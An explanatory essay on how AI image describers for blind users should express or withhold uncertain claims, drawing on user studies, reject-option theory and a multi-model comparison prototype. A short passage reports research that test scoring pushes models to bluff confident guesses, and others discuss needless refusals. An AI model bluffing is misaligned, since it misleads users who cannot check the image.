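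The woman can't tell from either phrase that the strength is the part more likely to be wrong. The first may lead her to trust the 8 mg too much, and the second may lead her to doubt the drug's name, which the system read correctly.

Attaching the doubt to the claim solves this. With "The strength might be 8 mg," she knows what to check, and the rest of the description is unaffected. She also learns that the label gives a strength, which she could miss if the system deleted doubtful claims. The drawback is that hedges take time to hear. Sighted readers can skim past them, but someone using a screen reader has to listen, and a description that qualified all twenty claims would be tiresome. A sensible compromise is to hedge only the claims below a threshold, the same ones a withholding system would delete.

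A hedge, like a refusal, is even more useful when the system explains why it is unsure, as long as it has identified the cause correctly. The system could also give alternatives, such as "8 mg, or possibly 6 mg", which a user can compare with what she remembers of her prescription.

Tone of voice can convey doubt without adding words, which makes it attractive for long descriptions. An assistant with its own voice, like the one in Meta's glasses, could slow down or sound hesitant at the doubtful word. This would not work everywhere, because a screen reader normally receives a description as plain text and reads it in the voice and at the speed the user has chosen. Google also delivers Chrome's descriptions through braille, which does not convey tone of voice.

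### When the hedge goes to the wrong person

Microsoft Office has also labeled image descriptions with a level of confidence. When someone inserted a picture, the software could write alternative text and add a comment such as "Description generated with high confidence". In *Everything you need to know to write effective alt text*, Microsoft tells authors to review the text and remove such comments.

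This is reasonable advice if the author compares the description with the picture. She then knows more about its accuracy than the score can show, and a blind reader gains little from hearing how confident a machine was in a sentence that a human has approved. But the author can see the picture, so she needs the hedge least. If she deletes the comment without checking the description, the blind reader gets a machine's guess with no sign that a machine wrote it.

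Each of the newer AI descriptions in Word and PowerPoint comes with a disclaimer from Microsoft that it may be inaccurate. Microsoft lists blurred, abstract and low-contrast images on a help page as among those likely to get worse descriptions, but the disclaimer is the same for every image. It therefore has the same strengths and weaknesses as the fixed label "Appears to be".

### How the current assistants word doubt

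The makers of today's assistants publish general warnings, and very little about how their products express doubt in a particular answer.

Be My Eyes, the company behind Be My AI, explains the most. According to *Using Be My AI*, the assistant prompts the user to take another picture if the first is out of focus, off centre, or lacks the information the user needs. On iPhones, it may also suggest calling a human volunteer when the light is too poor. Users can ask it directly whether a picture is out of focus or whether a certain item is in view. These features help with bad photos, but not when the model misreads a sharp one.

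Be My Eyes tells people not to use Be My AI for scanning medicines, reading dosages or other safety issues. A supporter of hedging could accept that rule and still point out that many people ignore such warnings, as Garg and colleagues' survey showed. The app still needs a response for someone who photographs a pill bottle anyway, and a blanket warning on a help page doesn't provide one.

Google's help page *Use image descriptions in TalkBack* contains one notice that generative AI is experimental, so some results may be inaccurate. Unlike the prefix in Chrome, this notice applies to the whole feature. Users will hear that a specific detail in a photo is uncertain only if Gemini's description includes that doubt.

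In its early days, Microsoft's Seeing AI used the word "probably" to express uncertainty. When a blind reviewer for Gadget Hacks pointed the app at the sky, it described the scene as "probably a man flying through the air on a cloudy day." For Narrator, the screen reader built into Windows, Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about rich image descriptions* warns in general terms that descriptions may be inaccurate, data from charts may be wrong and inferences about emotions may be mistaken.

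Meta is the least forthcoming of these companies. Its page for blind customers, *AI glasses empower people who are blind or low-vision*, has the headline "Confidence in every step" and no warning about accuracy. Its instructions for asking the glasses about one's surroundings have no warning either. Meta puts the warning in its terms of use, where, as UploadVR pointed out, it tells people not to rely on the AI. UploadVR also reports that Meta tuned the glasses to answer briefly unless the user turns on Detailed Responses. Brief answers help someone who needs to hear traffic, but they leave little room to express doubt.

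Meta does admit that its glasses make mistakes. The *Meta Glasses Training Guide for Blind and Low Vision Users* (2025), which it made with the Blinded Veterans Association, as announced in *How AI Glasses Are Empowering People With Disabilities* (2025), warns that the first answer may not be right and that it can take a few tries or a more specific question. But its section on money advises asking "what is the value of the bill I'm holding?" and promises that the glasses will then give the correct answer. A clear question can keep the glasses from misinterpreting the request, but they may still misread the banknote.

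The guide also suggests telling the glasses to remember that the wearer is blind and wants detailed descriptions on request. A user could presumably add that she wants to hear which details are uncertain. If the model can identify its doubtful claims, this would let her get hedges on individual claims without Meta having to build the feature.

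## The case for helping users check descriptions themselves

Withholding and hedging both require the system to detect when it is likely to be wrong. But the confidence score often comes from the same model and the same photo as the description. If glare makes a 6 look like an 8, the confidence score may be wrong too. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports research showing that AI systems cannot reliably distinguish their knowledge from their guesses. If so, the user needs evidence from outside the system.

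Asking the model whether it is sure doesn't give users a way to check its description. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people who used AI tools, and had some of them try Be My AI on a sample photo. It identified a dog as a Rottweiler and a guide dog. Three participants had doubts, one because Rottweilers are rarely guide dogs. Another asked if it was sure about the breed and got a confident reply. He then told it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, and it answered that it had assumed so because the picture showed a white cane. The second reply was more useful because it gave him a reason he could judge for himself, although the reason came from the same model.

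### The checks people already use

Blind people check descriptions in many ways, and the main difference between them is how much each check has in common with the original description:

| Check | New photo? | New model? | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the same app again | No | No | A mistake the model makes every time |
| Retake the photo | Yes | No | A mistake the model makes with any photo |
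| Try a second app | No | Perhaps | Print that the camera did not capture |
| Use touch, smell or memory | Not needed | Not needed | Differences in print, such as 6 mg and 8 mg |
| Ask a sighted person | Perhaps | Not needed | Anything the person misreads or overlooks |

A second app may not provide an independent check. In 2025, GPT-4o powered Be My AI and was also available in ChatGPT, so a user who compared the two may have been asking the same model twice.

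Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues interviewed 20 blind screen reader users for *Everyday Uncertainty* (2025) and found that they treated every answer as provisional, including answers from sighted people. One was about to microwave what Seeing AI had called a hot pie when he realised it was macaroni cheese. Another liked to have at least two sources when shopping for clothes, and combined the shop's label with the app's description. An accessibility engineer used AI on screenshots from a client because he already had a good idea of what they would show.

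Some checks are more sophisticated than repeating the question. Abdolrahmani and his co-authors describe how a blind researcher tested Be My AI on a radiator's control panel. He switched the buttons on and off and asked again, to see whether the answers changed as they should. Despite this effort, he still needed his partner, who could see the panel, to tell him later that many of the details were wrong. For example, Be My AI had described a green power button, but the button had no light.

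Retaking the photo is also less reliable than it seems. Chen and colleagues list trying new angles or backgrounds among several user habits reported in earlier research, such as Alharbi, Lor and colleagues' *Misfitting With AI* (2024). This helps if the photo was the problem, but every participant in Adnin and Das's study first blamed the photo for a wrong description, even when the model was at fault. For example, Be My AI consistently swapped the items in a person's left and right hands, and one participant wondered whether the upload had flipped the picture, which it hadn't.

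### When a check is worth the trouble

Adnin and Das found that four things affected whether users checked an answer: the context, the stakes, how easily they could verify it, and how believable it sounded. Someone cooking from a packet has more reason to check the allergen information than the heating time.

A simple formula shows how these fit together. As before, p is the chance that the description is right and L the loss from acting on a wrong one. Let d be the chance that the check would catch a mistake and C the cost of checking. Checking pays off on average when:

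(1 − p) × d × L > C

Suppose a mistake would cause the user 100 minutes of trouble, and a five-minute call to a friend would catch 90% of mistakes. If the description has a 15% chance of being wrong, the call saves 13.5 minutes on average and is well worth making. But if she thinks the chance is only 1%, she expects the call to save less than a minute, so she won't make it.

The user has to estimate p herself, and a detailed, fluent description will make her estimate too high. Even participants who were sceptical of AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions, partly because they were detailed. They also valued not having to ask a sighted person. So people are least likely to check the most plausible mistakes, which are the ones they most need help catching. This is a good reason for the app to run some checks without waiting for the user to become suspicious. Adnin and Das suggested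 that tools could put the same question to one model repeatedly, or to several models, and summarise any inconsistencies.

### Nine descriptions instead of one

Chen and colleagues built a prototype that does this. It works as follows:

1. The user uploads an image and types a question.
2. The prototype sends both to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, three times each, and gets nine descriptions.
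3. A fourth model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, splits each description into separate claims.
4. It groups the claims that concern the same thing. "A red shirt" and "a crimson top" count as the same claim, while "an orange shirt" goes into the group as a disagreement.
5. It merges everything into one long description, joining rival claims with "or" and noting how many of the nine descriptions support each.
6. It condenses the result into a short summary with three parts: agreements, disagreements and unique mentions, which are details that only one model gave.

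Asking each model three times reveals randomness in its answers, and using three models reveals differences in their visual abilities. For one picture of a living room, Claude described the main piece of furniture as a bed, while Gemini called it an armchair or couch. In another example, the merged description lists a coffee table's top as marble (56%), glass (33%) or wood (11%), corresponding to five, three and one of the nine descriptions.

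With the medicine bottle, the woman might hear that five descriptions gave the strength as 8 mg and four as 6 mg. She would know that she couldn't rely on either number, even if all nine descriptions sounded certain. (A system can also turn this kind of agreement into a confidence score.)

The wording of a question can also change the answer. When the researchers asked Gemini whether some clothes matched, the answer was that they didn't really match, but when they asked whether the clothes went well together, the answer was that they were a fairly standard casual combination. The prototype can rephrase questions to reveal such differences, but the researchers left this feature off by default because it might confuse people.

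### Fifteen people and nine difficult images

To test the prototype, Chen and colleagues asked 15 blind and low-vision people to find unreliable claims in descriptions of nine images. Six images came from VizWiz and three from Reddit. The researchers chose three images that models tend to misread, such as maps and charts, three of poor quality, and three that called for an opinion. Each person heard one description for three images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the remaining three. They had up to four minutes per image.

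| | Single description | List of nine | Merged description and summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct flags (total) | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False flags (total) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of these flags that were correct | 78% | 80% | 88% |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

A flag is correct if the claim it marks was false or nobody could verify it from the image. The totals leave out flags on matters of opinion and a few irrelevant comments.

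When participants had only a single description, with nothing to compare it to, they had little basis for judging its reliability. More than half of their flags were complaints about missing detail. One participant judged the description of a chart very reliable because it contained no words like "perhaps", although the chart was among the images that produced the most factual errors. Before the test, participants rated the reliability of AI descriptions in general at an average of 4.56 out of 7. They rated the single descriptions of these unusually difficult images higher, at 5.78, so their general caution didn't carry over to specific descriptions.

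When people had several descriptions to compare, inconsistencies accounted for about 95% of their flags. The share of flags that were correct rose slightly, so people hadn't simply become suspicious of everything. That would have increased false flags at least as fast as correct ones.

But the fivefold increase in correct flags, from 18 to 91, overstates the benefit. Nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one, and the merged version keeps every distinct claim, including the wrong ones. So some of the mistakes people caught would not have appeared in a single description, and catching those doesn't help the user. A fairer test would give everyone the same description, show half of them how other descriptions differed, and count how many of the mistakes in that description each group caught.

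The study used only difficult images, so it was sensible for participants to see the descriptions as less reliable. Without a set of easy images, the study can't show whether people would keep trusting descriptions that deserved it. There is some reason to doubt that they would. One participant flagged a correct claim about Romania on a map because it appeared in only some of the models' descriptions. Different models' descriptions of a complicated picture include different details, so a detail that appears only once may be invented, or it may be accurate and missing from the others. With a clear photo and a better model, a larger share of the flags might be false, as with the filters that delete doubtful claims.

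The study also supports comparison in general more strongly than it supports the merged summary. Both the list and the summary were a statistically significant improvement over a single description, but Chen and colleagues report no significant difference between the two in the number of flags. The stronger argument for the summary is that people found it much easier to use.

### When the models agree on a mistake

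Comparing descriptions doesn't reveal a mistake that every model makes, and it may even do harm by making users more confident in that mistake. One participant said that she felt "pretty secure" about the points on which all the models agreed. That confidence isn't always justified, because all four of Garg and colleagues' models got a blurred box of Mucinex wrong.

How much agreement is worth depends on why the models make mistakes. Suppose two apps each misread the strength on 20% of medicine bottles, and that when both are wrong they give the same wrong number. The table shows how often the user would be misled when the apps agree:

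| Cause of the mistakes | Wrong when both apps agree |
|---|---|
| Unrelated in the two apps | 6% |
| Half from a shared cause, such as glare | 14% |
| All from a shared cause | 20% |

In the first case, both apps are right on 64% of bottles and both wrong on 4%, so 4 out of every 68 matching answers are wrong. In the last, the second app adds nothing. All the models receive the same photo, with any blur or glare, so the benefit is probably well short of the best case. Taking a second photo from a different angle and giving it to a different model would be a better test than giving both models the same one. Chen and colleagues list multiple images as an option in their framework, but the prototype doesn't use it.

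### The cost in time and listening

To compare descriptions, a screen reader user has to hear them one after another and remember what each contained. GPT-4V's answers averaged 73 words, which take about 15 seconds to hear at 300 words a minute. Nine answers of that length take more than two minutes. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list gave them too much to process.

Eleven participants preferred the short summary, and some found the long merged version overwhelming. Participants disagreed about how the descriptions should convey the level of support for each claim. Five liked to know which models had made each claim, four preferred percentages, four wanted neither because the text flowed better without them, and two chose phrases such as "poorly supported".

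The summary saves time by relying on another model. If Gemini 2.5 Pro drops a disagreement or puts a claim in the wrong group, the user won't know unless she goes back to the nine original descriptions. Answering one question also takes nine requests, plus merging the results.

These drawbacks are hard to justify for a holiday photo, and participants seemed to agree. When they could try the prototype on their own images, 14 of the 18 images they chose involved high stakes, such as health, appliances or the path of a tornado. A sensible app would give one description by default and offer the comparison when the user asks or the subject is risky. The comparison could also leave out trivial differences.

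Disagreements between models may be most useful as a guide to what people should check by other means. One participant noticed that the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, and pointed out that he could find out by holding it. He would then know which model to be wary of. He couldn't tell by touch whether the dose on the label was 6 mg or 8 mg, but he would at least know what to ask the pharmacist.

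Checking has to come earlier when AI acts for the user rather than only describing things. Zhang and Akter (2026) warn that when an agent carries out a task over many steps, one unnoticed error may spread irreversibly before the user gets any feedback. For a blind user, a comparison at the end could be too late. Chen and colleagues suggest that an agent filling in a travel claim, for example, could have several models work on the form and, before submitting anything, alert the user to the steps where their outputs differ.

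### Exploring the image piece by piece

Another way to help people check a caption is to let them examine what is in the image. ImageExplorer, an app that researchers introduced in 2022, lets them do this by touch. According to the University of Michigan's *ImageExplorer* page, several models detect the objects in a picture, and the app arranges those objects in two layers. Users move a finger over the screen to hear the main objects and how they relate, and can then open an object to hear about its parts. Sounds guide them, and the app reports their progress so that they don't miss anything.

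Checking an image's details can expose a mistake because the details may not fit the caption. If a caption mentions a man singing into a microphone, but the object in his hand is identified as an ice cream, at least one of the two descriptions is wrong. Checking also shows the user where things are, which a sentence often doesn't.

*Beyond Being Accurate* (Kim, Oskiper and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the original study, exploring images in this way made blind participants more sceptical of AI errors than reading captions did. That is encouraging, but the object labels also come from AI. If the same blur caused errors in both the caption and the labels, they could agree and both be wrong.

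*ImageExplorer Deployment* (2024), a study of the app's first year of public use, also notes that exploring images by touch may take longer and be more mentally demanding than using text. In that year, 371 people uploaded 651 images, fewer than two each on average. Few of them can have used the app daily, though the figures don't show whether the effort put them off or they preferred another app.

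Many people now explore an image by asking a chatbot follow-up questions instead. This is quicker, but they have to know what to ask. In Kim and colleagues' own study, ten blind and low-vision people asked questions about 3D models and then rebuilt them in clay. Sighted researchers played the AI and answered from scripts, so invented details were not the problem. Participants could form a general impression of an object but didn't learn enough to specify changes to it, partly because they couldn't ask about features they didn't know existed. A medicine label is simpler than a 3D model, but the woman with the bottle has a similar problem with the alcohol warning on its side. If she asks whether there are any warnings, she can get the accurate answer that none are visible in the photo.

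### Handing over to a person

A sighted person can often resolve doubt about an image description, and an app can make it easy to reach one. Be My Eyes connects users with volunteers, and Aira connects them with trained professionals. If the user needs a medicine label read, a person on a live video call can also ask them to turn the bottle, and may notice a warning on its side.

Yet many people hesitate to switch from the AI to a human helper. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study worried that the quality of help would vary and that they would have to start again with a stranger after spending time on the AI. Some had met volunteers who were anxious or made assumptions about what they could do. Many would call a volunteer only when the benefit was clear, such as when they needed to find one piece of information in a large space. Others chose someone they knew. One woman asked her mother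 about colours, her father about cars and an artist friend about art.

*More Than Just Access* (Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter, 2026), based on interviews with 19 blind and low-vision people, reports that AI tools are beginning to replace requests such as asking a relative to read a label. This gives people more independence, but it also removes a check that used to be routine.

One of Tang and colleagues' participants let Be My AI describe everything first, which was faster, and then asked a volunteer a specific question if he needed to. An app could support this compromise by passing the photo and the doubtful detail on to the volunteer, so that the user doesn't have to explain them again.

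A request for a second opinion from a sighted person should probably leave out the AI's answer. Another participant recalled an online post about a photo in which AI had described a person's hands as resting on a braille book. An Aira agent agreed, but when the poster shared the photo with a group, the "book" turned out to look more like a sheet of candy buttons, which are sweets stuck to paper in rows of dots. The agent may have made the same mistake independently, or may have seen a braille book because the description mentioned one. Asking "What strength is on the label?" instead of "Does this say 8 mg?" avoids suggesting an answer.

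Nobody seems to have measured how often a handover from AI to a person catches a mistake, or how long the handover takes. A trial could measure this by giving participants photos that the AI had misread and recording who asked for help, what they asked and whether they ended up with the right answer.

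## What a missing description costs compared with a wrong one

A blind user often has no time to check a description and nobody to ask, so the system's choice between a doubtful guess and silence matters a great deal. The right choice depends on how much a wrong description would harm her compared with having none.

### Deriving the threshold

The earlier formula for gains and losses applied to a user who had already heard a description and was deciding whether to act on it. The system must first decide whether to give a description at all, so its calculation must also include the loss from silence. Let b be the value of a correct description, c the loss from a wrong one, s the loss from silence and p the probability that the description is correct.

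1. If the system answers, the result is worth p × b − (1 − p) × c on average.
2. If it stays silent, the result is worth −s.
3. So it should answer when p × b − (1 − p) × c ≥ −s.
4. Gathering the terms with p on one side gives p × (b + c) ≥ c − s, and therefore:

p ≥ (c − s) ÷ (b + c)

If silence does no harm, this is the same as the user's rule. The more harm silence does, the lower the threshold, and once silence is as bad as an error, the system should always guess. Silence can also help. If a refusal leads the woman with the medicine bottle to ring a pharmacist, who tells her the right strength, she may be better off than if the system had guessed.

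The rule is much older than AI image descriptions. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the best way for a pattern recognition system to reject doubtful cases. In the version researchers now use, a right answer has a loss of 0, an error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of d, and the system answers only when p is above 1 − d. The two versions match when each outcome is measured by how much worse it is than a right description. Silence is worse by b + s and an error by b + c, so d is (b + s) ÷ (b + c), and 1 − d is the threshold above.

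Under Chow's rule, the system doesn't need to know p exactly. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when d is 0.2, the system should answer if p is 0.88 and also if it is 0.96, because both are above 0.8.

Many designers would rather not assign a number to the harm of silence. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, note that this is hard when the harms of errors and silence are measured in different units, as with an allergic reaction and a two-minute wait. A designer can instead cap the error rate among answers and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise errors. Franc and colleagues proved that both of these approaches, like assigning numbers to the harms, lead to the same kind of rule, with a cut-off for how risky an answer may be. So a designer who picks a threshold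 has also assigned a number to the harm of an error, perhaps without realising it. With b = 1 and s = 0.2, a threshold of 0.80 is right only if the harm of a wrong description is exactly 5.

A cap on errors also limits only the average error rate. Suppose the cap is 2%, and a system reads 90 medicine labels with a 0.5% chance of error on each and another 10 with a 15% chance on each. It will make about two mistakes in 100 and stay within the cap, but ten people will have heard a medicine strength that had a 15% chance of being wrong.

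### A shirt and a medicine bottle

Here are two cases with invented costs. In both, a right description is worth 1 and silence costs 0.2.

| | Shirt colour | Medicine dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong description (c) | 1 | 50 |
| Calculation | (1 − 0.2) ÷ (1 + 1) | (50 − 0.2) ÷ (1 + 50) |
| Threshold | 0.40 | about 0.98 |

The system should name the colour of the shirt even when its answer is slightly more likely to be wrong than right, but it should read out the dose only if it would be wrong less than about once in 40 times. The misread "8 mg" in the earlier example had a score of 0.55, which is high enough for naming the colour but too low for reading out the dose.

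No single threshold suits both kinds of question. If the system can't tell them apart, and one question in ten is about a dose, a wrong answer is on average 5.9 times as bad as no answer, and the best compromise is a threshold of 0.83. The system would then refuse to name the colour of a shirt when it was 80% sure, which is annoying, and would read out a dose when it was 85% sure, which is dangerous.

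The threshold for medicine depends heavily on the assumption that a missing description does little harm, which is true if she can ring a pharmacist. If it is the middle of the night and missing a dose would itself be dangerous, the harm might be 10 instead of 0.2, and the threshold would fall to 0.78. The people who told the American Foundation for the Blind that unreadable labels had put them in hospital would presumably rate the harm higher than 0.2.

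A very high threshold is also hard to apply. A developer needs a couple of thousand graded answers to tell whether answers with a certain score are right 97% or 98% of the time, but only a few dozen to tell 40% from 60%.

### Ten descriptions and five thresholds

A developer picks a threshold by trying several on descriptions that people have already graded. Suppose there are ten descriptions, of which five are right, with scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.62, and five are wrong, with scores of 0.98, 0.70, 0.55, 0.40 and 0.25. The last two columns show the total value of all ten outcomes, first if every description were of a shirt, then if every one were of a dose.

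| Threshold | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total value, shirts | Total value, doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 0 | −245 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 37.5% | 1.6 | −145.4 |
| 0.60 | 70% | 28.6% | **2.4** | −95.6 |
| 0.75 | 50% | 20% | 2.0 | −47 |
| 0.97 | 10% | 100% | −2.8 | −51.8 |
| Always silent | 0% | none given | −2.0 | **−2.0** |

For shirts, a threshold of 0.60 is better than 0.75, even though 0.75 has the lowest error rate. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 adds one right description and one wrong one, which cancel out, and leaves two fewer people without a description.

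For doses, the best policy is to say nothing at all, because the description with the highest score is wrong. At a threshold of 0.97, that confident error is the only thing left. Raising the threshold usually lowers the error rate, but here the last step takes it from 20% to 100%. (The formula also assumes calibrated scores, and these are too high: they average 0.71, though only half the descriptions are right. That is why 0.60 does better for shirts than the 0.40 calculated above.)

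In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, participants asked 549 questions that could be answered from their photos. The app declined 59 of these, ignored 4, and failed to respond to another 18 for technical reasons, so coverage was about 85%. About 122 of its answers were wholly or partly wrong, an error rate of about 26%. The app also didn't obviously decline the right questions. It declined one answerable question in nine, yet when one participant sent unreadable text, it tried to answer and sounded confident.

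### What silence costs in practice

A refusal usually means taking another photo. Nearly half of the people Garg and colleagues surveyed said it took two to four minutes to get what they wanted from the AI tool they used most, and 63% said they usually needed two or three photos, so one more photo probably adds about a minute. That is a long delay for someone checking the colour of a shirt, but a short one for someone who needs to read a medication dose correctly.

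A missing description is a bigger problem when the user doesn't know what to change about the photo. Only six of the 86 respondents were very or extremely confident that they would know why a photo wasn't good enough, even after the tool told them it wasn't. One wrote that many blind people have been blind since birth and that how to deal with photos "completely escapes us".

The other way out is to ask a person, which has its own price. When personal privacy mattered most, 56% would mostly or always use only AI, often because they found it embarrassing to discuss personal matters with someone else. For a pregnancy test, then, silence may cost nearly as much as an error. (One respondent's tool identified a pregnancy test as a pen, which at least was unlikely to fool anyone.)

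### What blind people say they want

The most direct evidence on errors and omissions is also the thinnest, because MacLeod and colleagues put the choice to six people but report only three of the answers. Two came from the software developer who wanted more information and the woman who wanted captions she could safely retweet. The third came from a man who accepted some risk because he expected the captions to be fairly accurate most of the time.

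The woman's caution makes sense, since an error in public is more embarrassing than one in private. One caption in the study guessed that a photo of Hillary Clinton walking onto a stage showed a man doing a skateboard trick at night. The woman said she would probably have retweeted it as a skateboarder, and her friends would then have asked why she was posting about politics, though she also said she normally asks her daughter before retweeting a picture. Despite her stated preference for caution, she would probably have made the mistake she wanted to avoid.

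The difference between looking at photos and sharing them also appears in a study of Facebook users, *The Effect of Computer-Generated Descriptions on Photo-Sharing Experiences* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2017). The researchers interviewed 12 visually impaired people and gave six of them an app that described the photos on their own phones. Over a week, these six used the descriptions to browse their albums six times on average but posted only twice. They liked the descriptions for finding photos and recalling memories, but still wanted a sighted person's opinion before posting. One of the 12 had once posted a photo sideways, and when somebody told her, she was so embarrassed that she preferred not to upload any more. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people need much more accuracy and detail when they share photos than when they look at other people's. However, they based this on a comparison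 with earlier research and didn't test the same people on both tasks.

Garg and colleagues' survey is larger and covers more everyday tasks. About two-thirds of respondents would mostly or always use AI alone to identify toiletries or an unknown item at home, but only 37% would for allergens and 28% for expiry dates. When safety mattered most, 53% leaned towards a human. These results fit the idea that people want a higher threshold when mistakes are more serious, but they don't prove it. Expiry dates are also small and hard to photograph, which may be why respondents trusted AI even less with those than with medicine labels (45%).

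The survey didn't ask people to choose between errors and omissions. In their comments for developers, respondents wanted both fixed. One wrote, "I need accuracy and precise captions," and another wrote, "Be more specific!"

One of their examples shows that the harm from a mistake can depend on the answer as well as the question. A tool had mistaken tinned pears for tinned peaches, and the respondent's husband is very allergic to peaches. That mistake would only have led him to avoid pears he could safely eat, but describing peaches as pears could have caused an allergic reaction. In a household like this, the system should need much more confidence to say "pears" than to say "peaches". *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes separate thresholds for separate answers in software that classifies satellite and similar images, although it does so because the estimated probabilities contain errors.

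Research on other tools supports this. *Not All Errors are Created Equal* (2016) surveyed 41 blind people about three kinds of error that an indoor navigation aid might make, and found that their tolerance depended on the kind of error and the setting. They were predicting how they would react to errors they had not experienced. *Når generativ AI fejler* ("When generative AI fails"), a Danish master's thesis (Paasch, 2025), found that six blind users' trust in Be My AI depended on the task, their location and the consequences of a mistake.

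None of these studies measured b, c or s, so developers still have to guess them. They could avoid most of the guessing by asking a large group of blind people, for each of a dozen tasks, how likely an error would have to be before they would rather hear nothing. An answer of 60% for shirts would mean a confidence threshold of 0.40.

### Who should set the threshold?

The developer usually sets the confidence threshold. This makes some sense, because a developer can grade thousands of descriptions and find out how often those with a given confidence score are right, which no user can do alone. But the developer doesn't know what a particular user will do with a description. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes more generally that methods like Chow's need information about costs that is usually missing in practice.

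A developer who never chooses a confidence threshold may still end up with a bad one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) looked at ten popular tests of AI models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a wrong answer scores no worse than declining to answer, so the best threshold is zero and a model should always guess. They argue that this encourages models to bluff. They also think it impractical to base the penalty for errors on real-world harm, since that depends on the problem, the application and the users.

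They propose putting the threshold in the instructions. For example, the instructions could tell the model to answer only if it is more than 90% confident, because a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses 9. This is the formula above with b = 1, s = 0 and c = 9. For any threshold t, the penalty for a mistake is t ÷ (1 − t).

According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), most earlier training methods that rewarded abstention built in a fixed attitude to risk, and an attempt to teach models to follow different confidence targets did not make them behave differently. The paper presents a training method that lets a model abstain more or less often depending on the target in the prompt. If this works as well for questions about photos, a user could set the same model's target to 0.40 for a shirt and 0.98 for a dose.

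Users may not bother to set their own confidence threshold. *Say It My Way* (2026) observed 11 blind people using a conversational system in the lab and in daily life. They mostly asked questions without telling the system how to answer. "I don't think it will come natural," said one. Very few people would adjust a slider marked from 0 to 1, and anyone who set it once and forgot about it would again have a single threshold for everything. Letting people add "only if you're sure" or "just guess" to a question would be more natural.

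The system could also infer the stakes from the task. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of rejection, and so the threshold, varies by input. The difficulty is knowing the task. A question like "What colour is this shirt?" reveals it, but Be My AI, as *Say It My Way* describes it, did not let users send a question with their first photo. Six of the 11 participants considered this a critical limitation, mainly because they had to sit through long descriptions before they could ask for what they needed. Paasch calls this design "image first, intention after". It also means that the system has to choose a threshold for the first description before it knows what the description is for.

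It can still look at what is in the photo and be more careful with medicines, allergens and appliance controls. This will sometimes be wrong. Someone may photograph a box of tablets only to find out which shelf it is on, and the colour of a shirt matters more than usual on the way to a funeral. With the invented costs above, though, the two ways of misjudging the stakes are far from equal:

| Mistake about the task | Chance of being right | Average loss |
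|---|---|---|
| Reading out a dose because the system used the shirt threshold | 60% | 19.2 |
| Refusing to name a shirt's colour because it used the dose threshold | 90% | 1.0 |

Developers should probably set a high confidence threshold for a short list of dangerous subjects and a low one for everything else, and let users override either on request.

### Is withholding paternalistic?

The objection to any high threshold is that it treats blind adults as unable to handle uncertain information. Sighted people see blurred labels and ambiguous photos all the time, and nobody hides these to protect them. *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) suggests that Facebook might be paternalistic if it removed every visual detail that hints at a person's gender from its image descriptions, because blind users could not then judge for themselves. It quotes a blind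 participant in earlier research who said that if sighted people get clues from a photo, "we should be given comparable information".

A sighted person who looks at a blurred label can see the blur, but a blind person who hears "8 mg" gets the system's conclusion without the evidence that would make her doubt it. Presenting every guess as fact doesn't respect her judgement, because it gives her nothing to judge. Developers have to choose a confidence threshold in any case, since passing on every guess means setting it at zero.

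This is a good argument against stating every guess flatly, but a much weaker one against giving the guess with a warning, since the warning supplies at least part of the missing evidence. Anyone who still favors withholding the guess then has to show that warnings don't work, or work too poorly for the subject in question.

A system can avoid most of the dispute by letting the user reverse the decision. It could say, "I can't read the strength reliably. Do you want my best guess?" The developer's threshold then determines only what she hears first. Answering one extra question is a trivial burden when she is checking a dose, but it would soon become irritating when she is sorting shirts. This approach wouldn't work when a screen reader goes through a list of web images without any conversation. When the user can reply, though, it is hard to see a good reason to refuse an adult who has heard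 the warning and still wants the guess.

### Silence by policy

Sometimes a system withholds a detail that it has recognised correctly. Facebook's engineers started with 200 things that often appear in photos and removed 103, some because they were hard for software to learn and others for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. They left out "man" and "woman" because, they said, gender is more complex and personal than what a photo shows, and "young" because people disagree about what it means.

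Facebook's system could mention race, but only with much higher confidence than the usual 80% or so, according to press reports that Hanley and colleagues cite. In principle, then, a better recogniser would lead Facebook's descriptions to mention race more often, but they would still leave out gender. In 2020, Google's image recognition service for developers stopped labelling people as men or women, but Amazon's was still predicting one or the other from people's faces in 2021.

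The threshold formula can accommodate this with one more term. Suppose that labelling someone harms the person in the photo by h, whether or not the label is right. The system should then answer when:

p ≥ (c + h − s) ÷ (b + c)

If h is greater than b + s, the threshold is above 1, and no confidence score is high enough. Adopting a policy of silence means judging h to be that large. Such a policy is also harder to call paternalistic, since its purpose is partly to protect someone other than the user.

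Omitting details still disadvantages blind users. Hanley and colleagues compare Facebook with two American museums that write their descriptions by hand. One of them, the Cooper Hewitt in New York, bases its guidelines on the rule that if a person can see something, "it should be shared with those who cannot see it". The guidelines recommend describing skin tone where it is clearly visible, and gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, warns that leaving a subject out because it is difficult leads to "implicit censorship". However, museums have a much easier job than Facebook. One of the two had a collection of 2,500 pieces, while Facebook users were uploading 350 million images a day. A curator can also often find out how the person in a portrait describes themselves.

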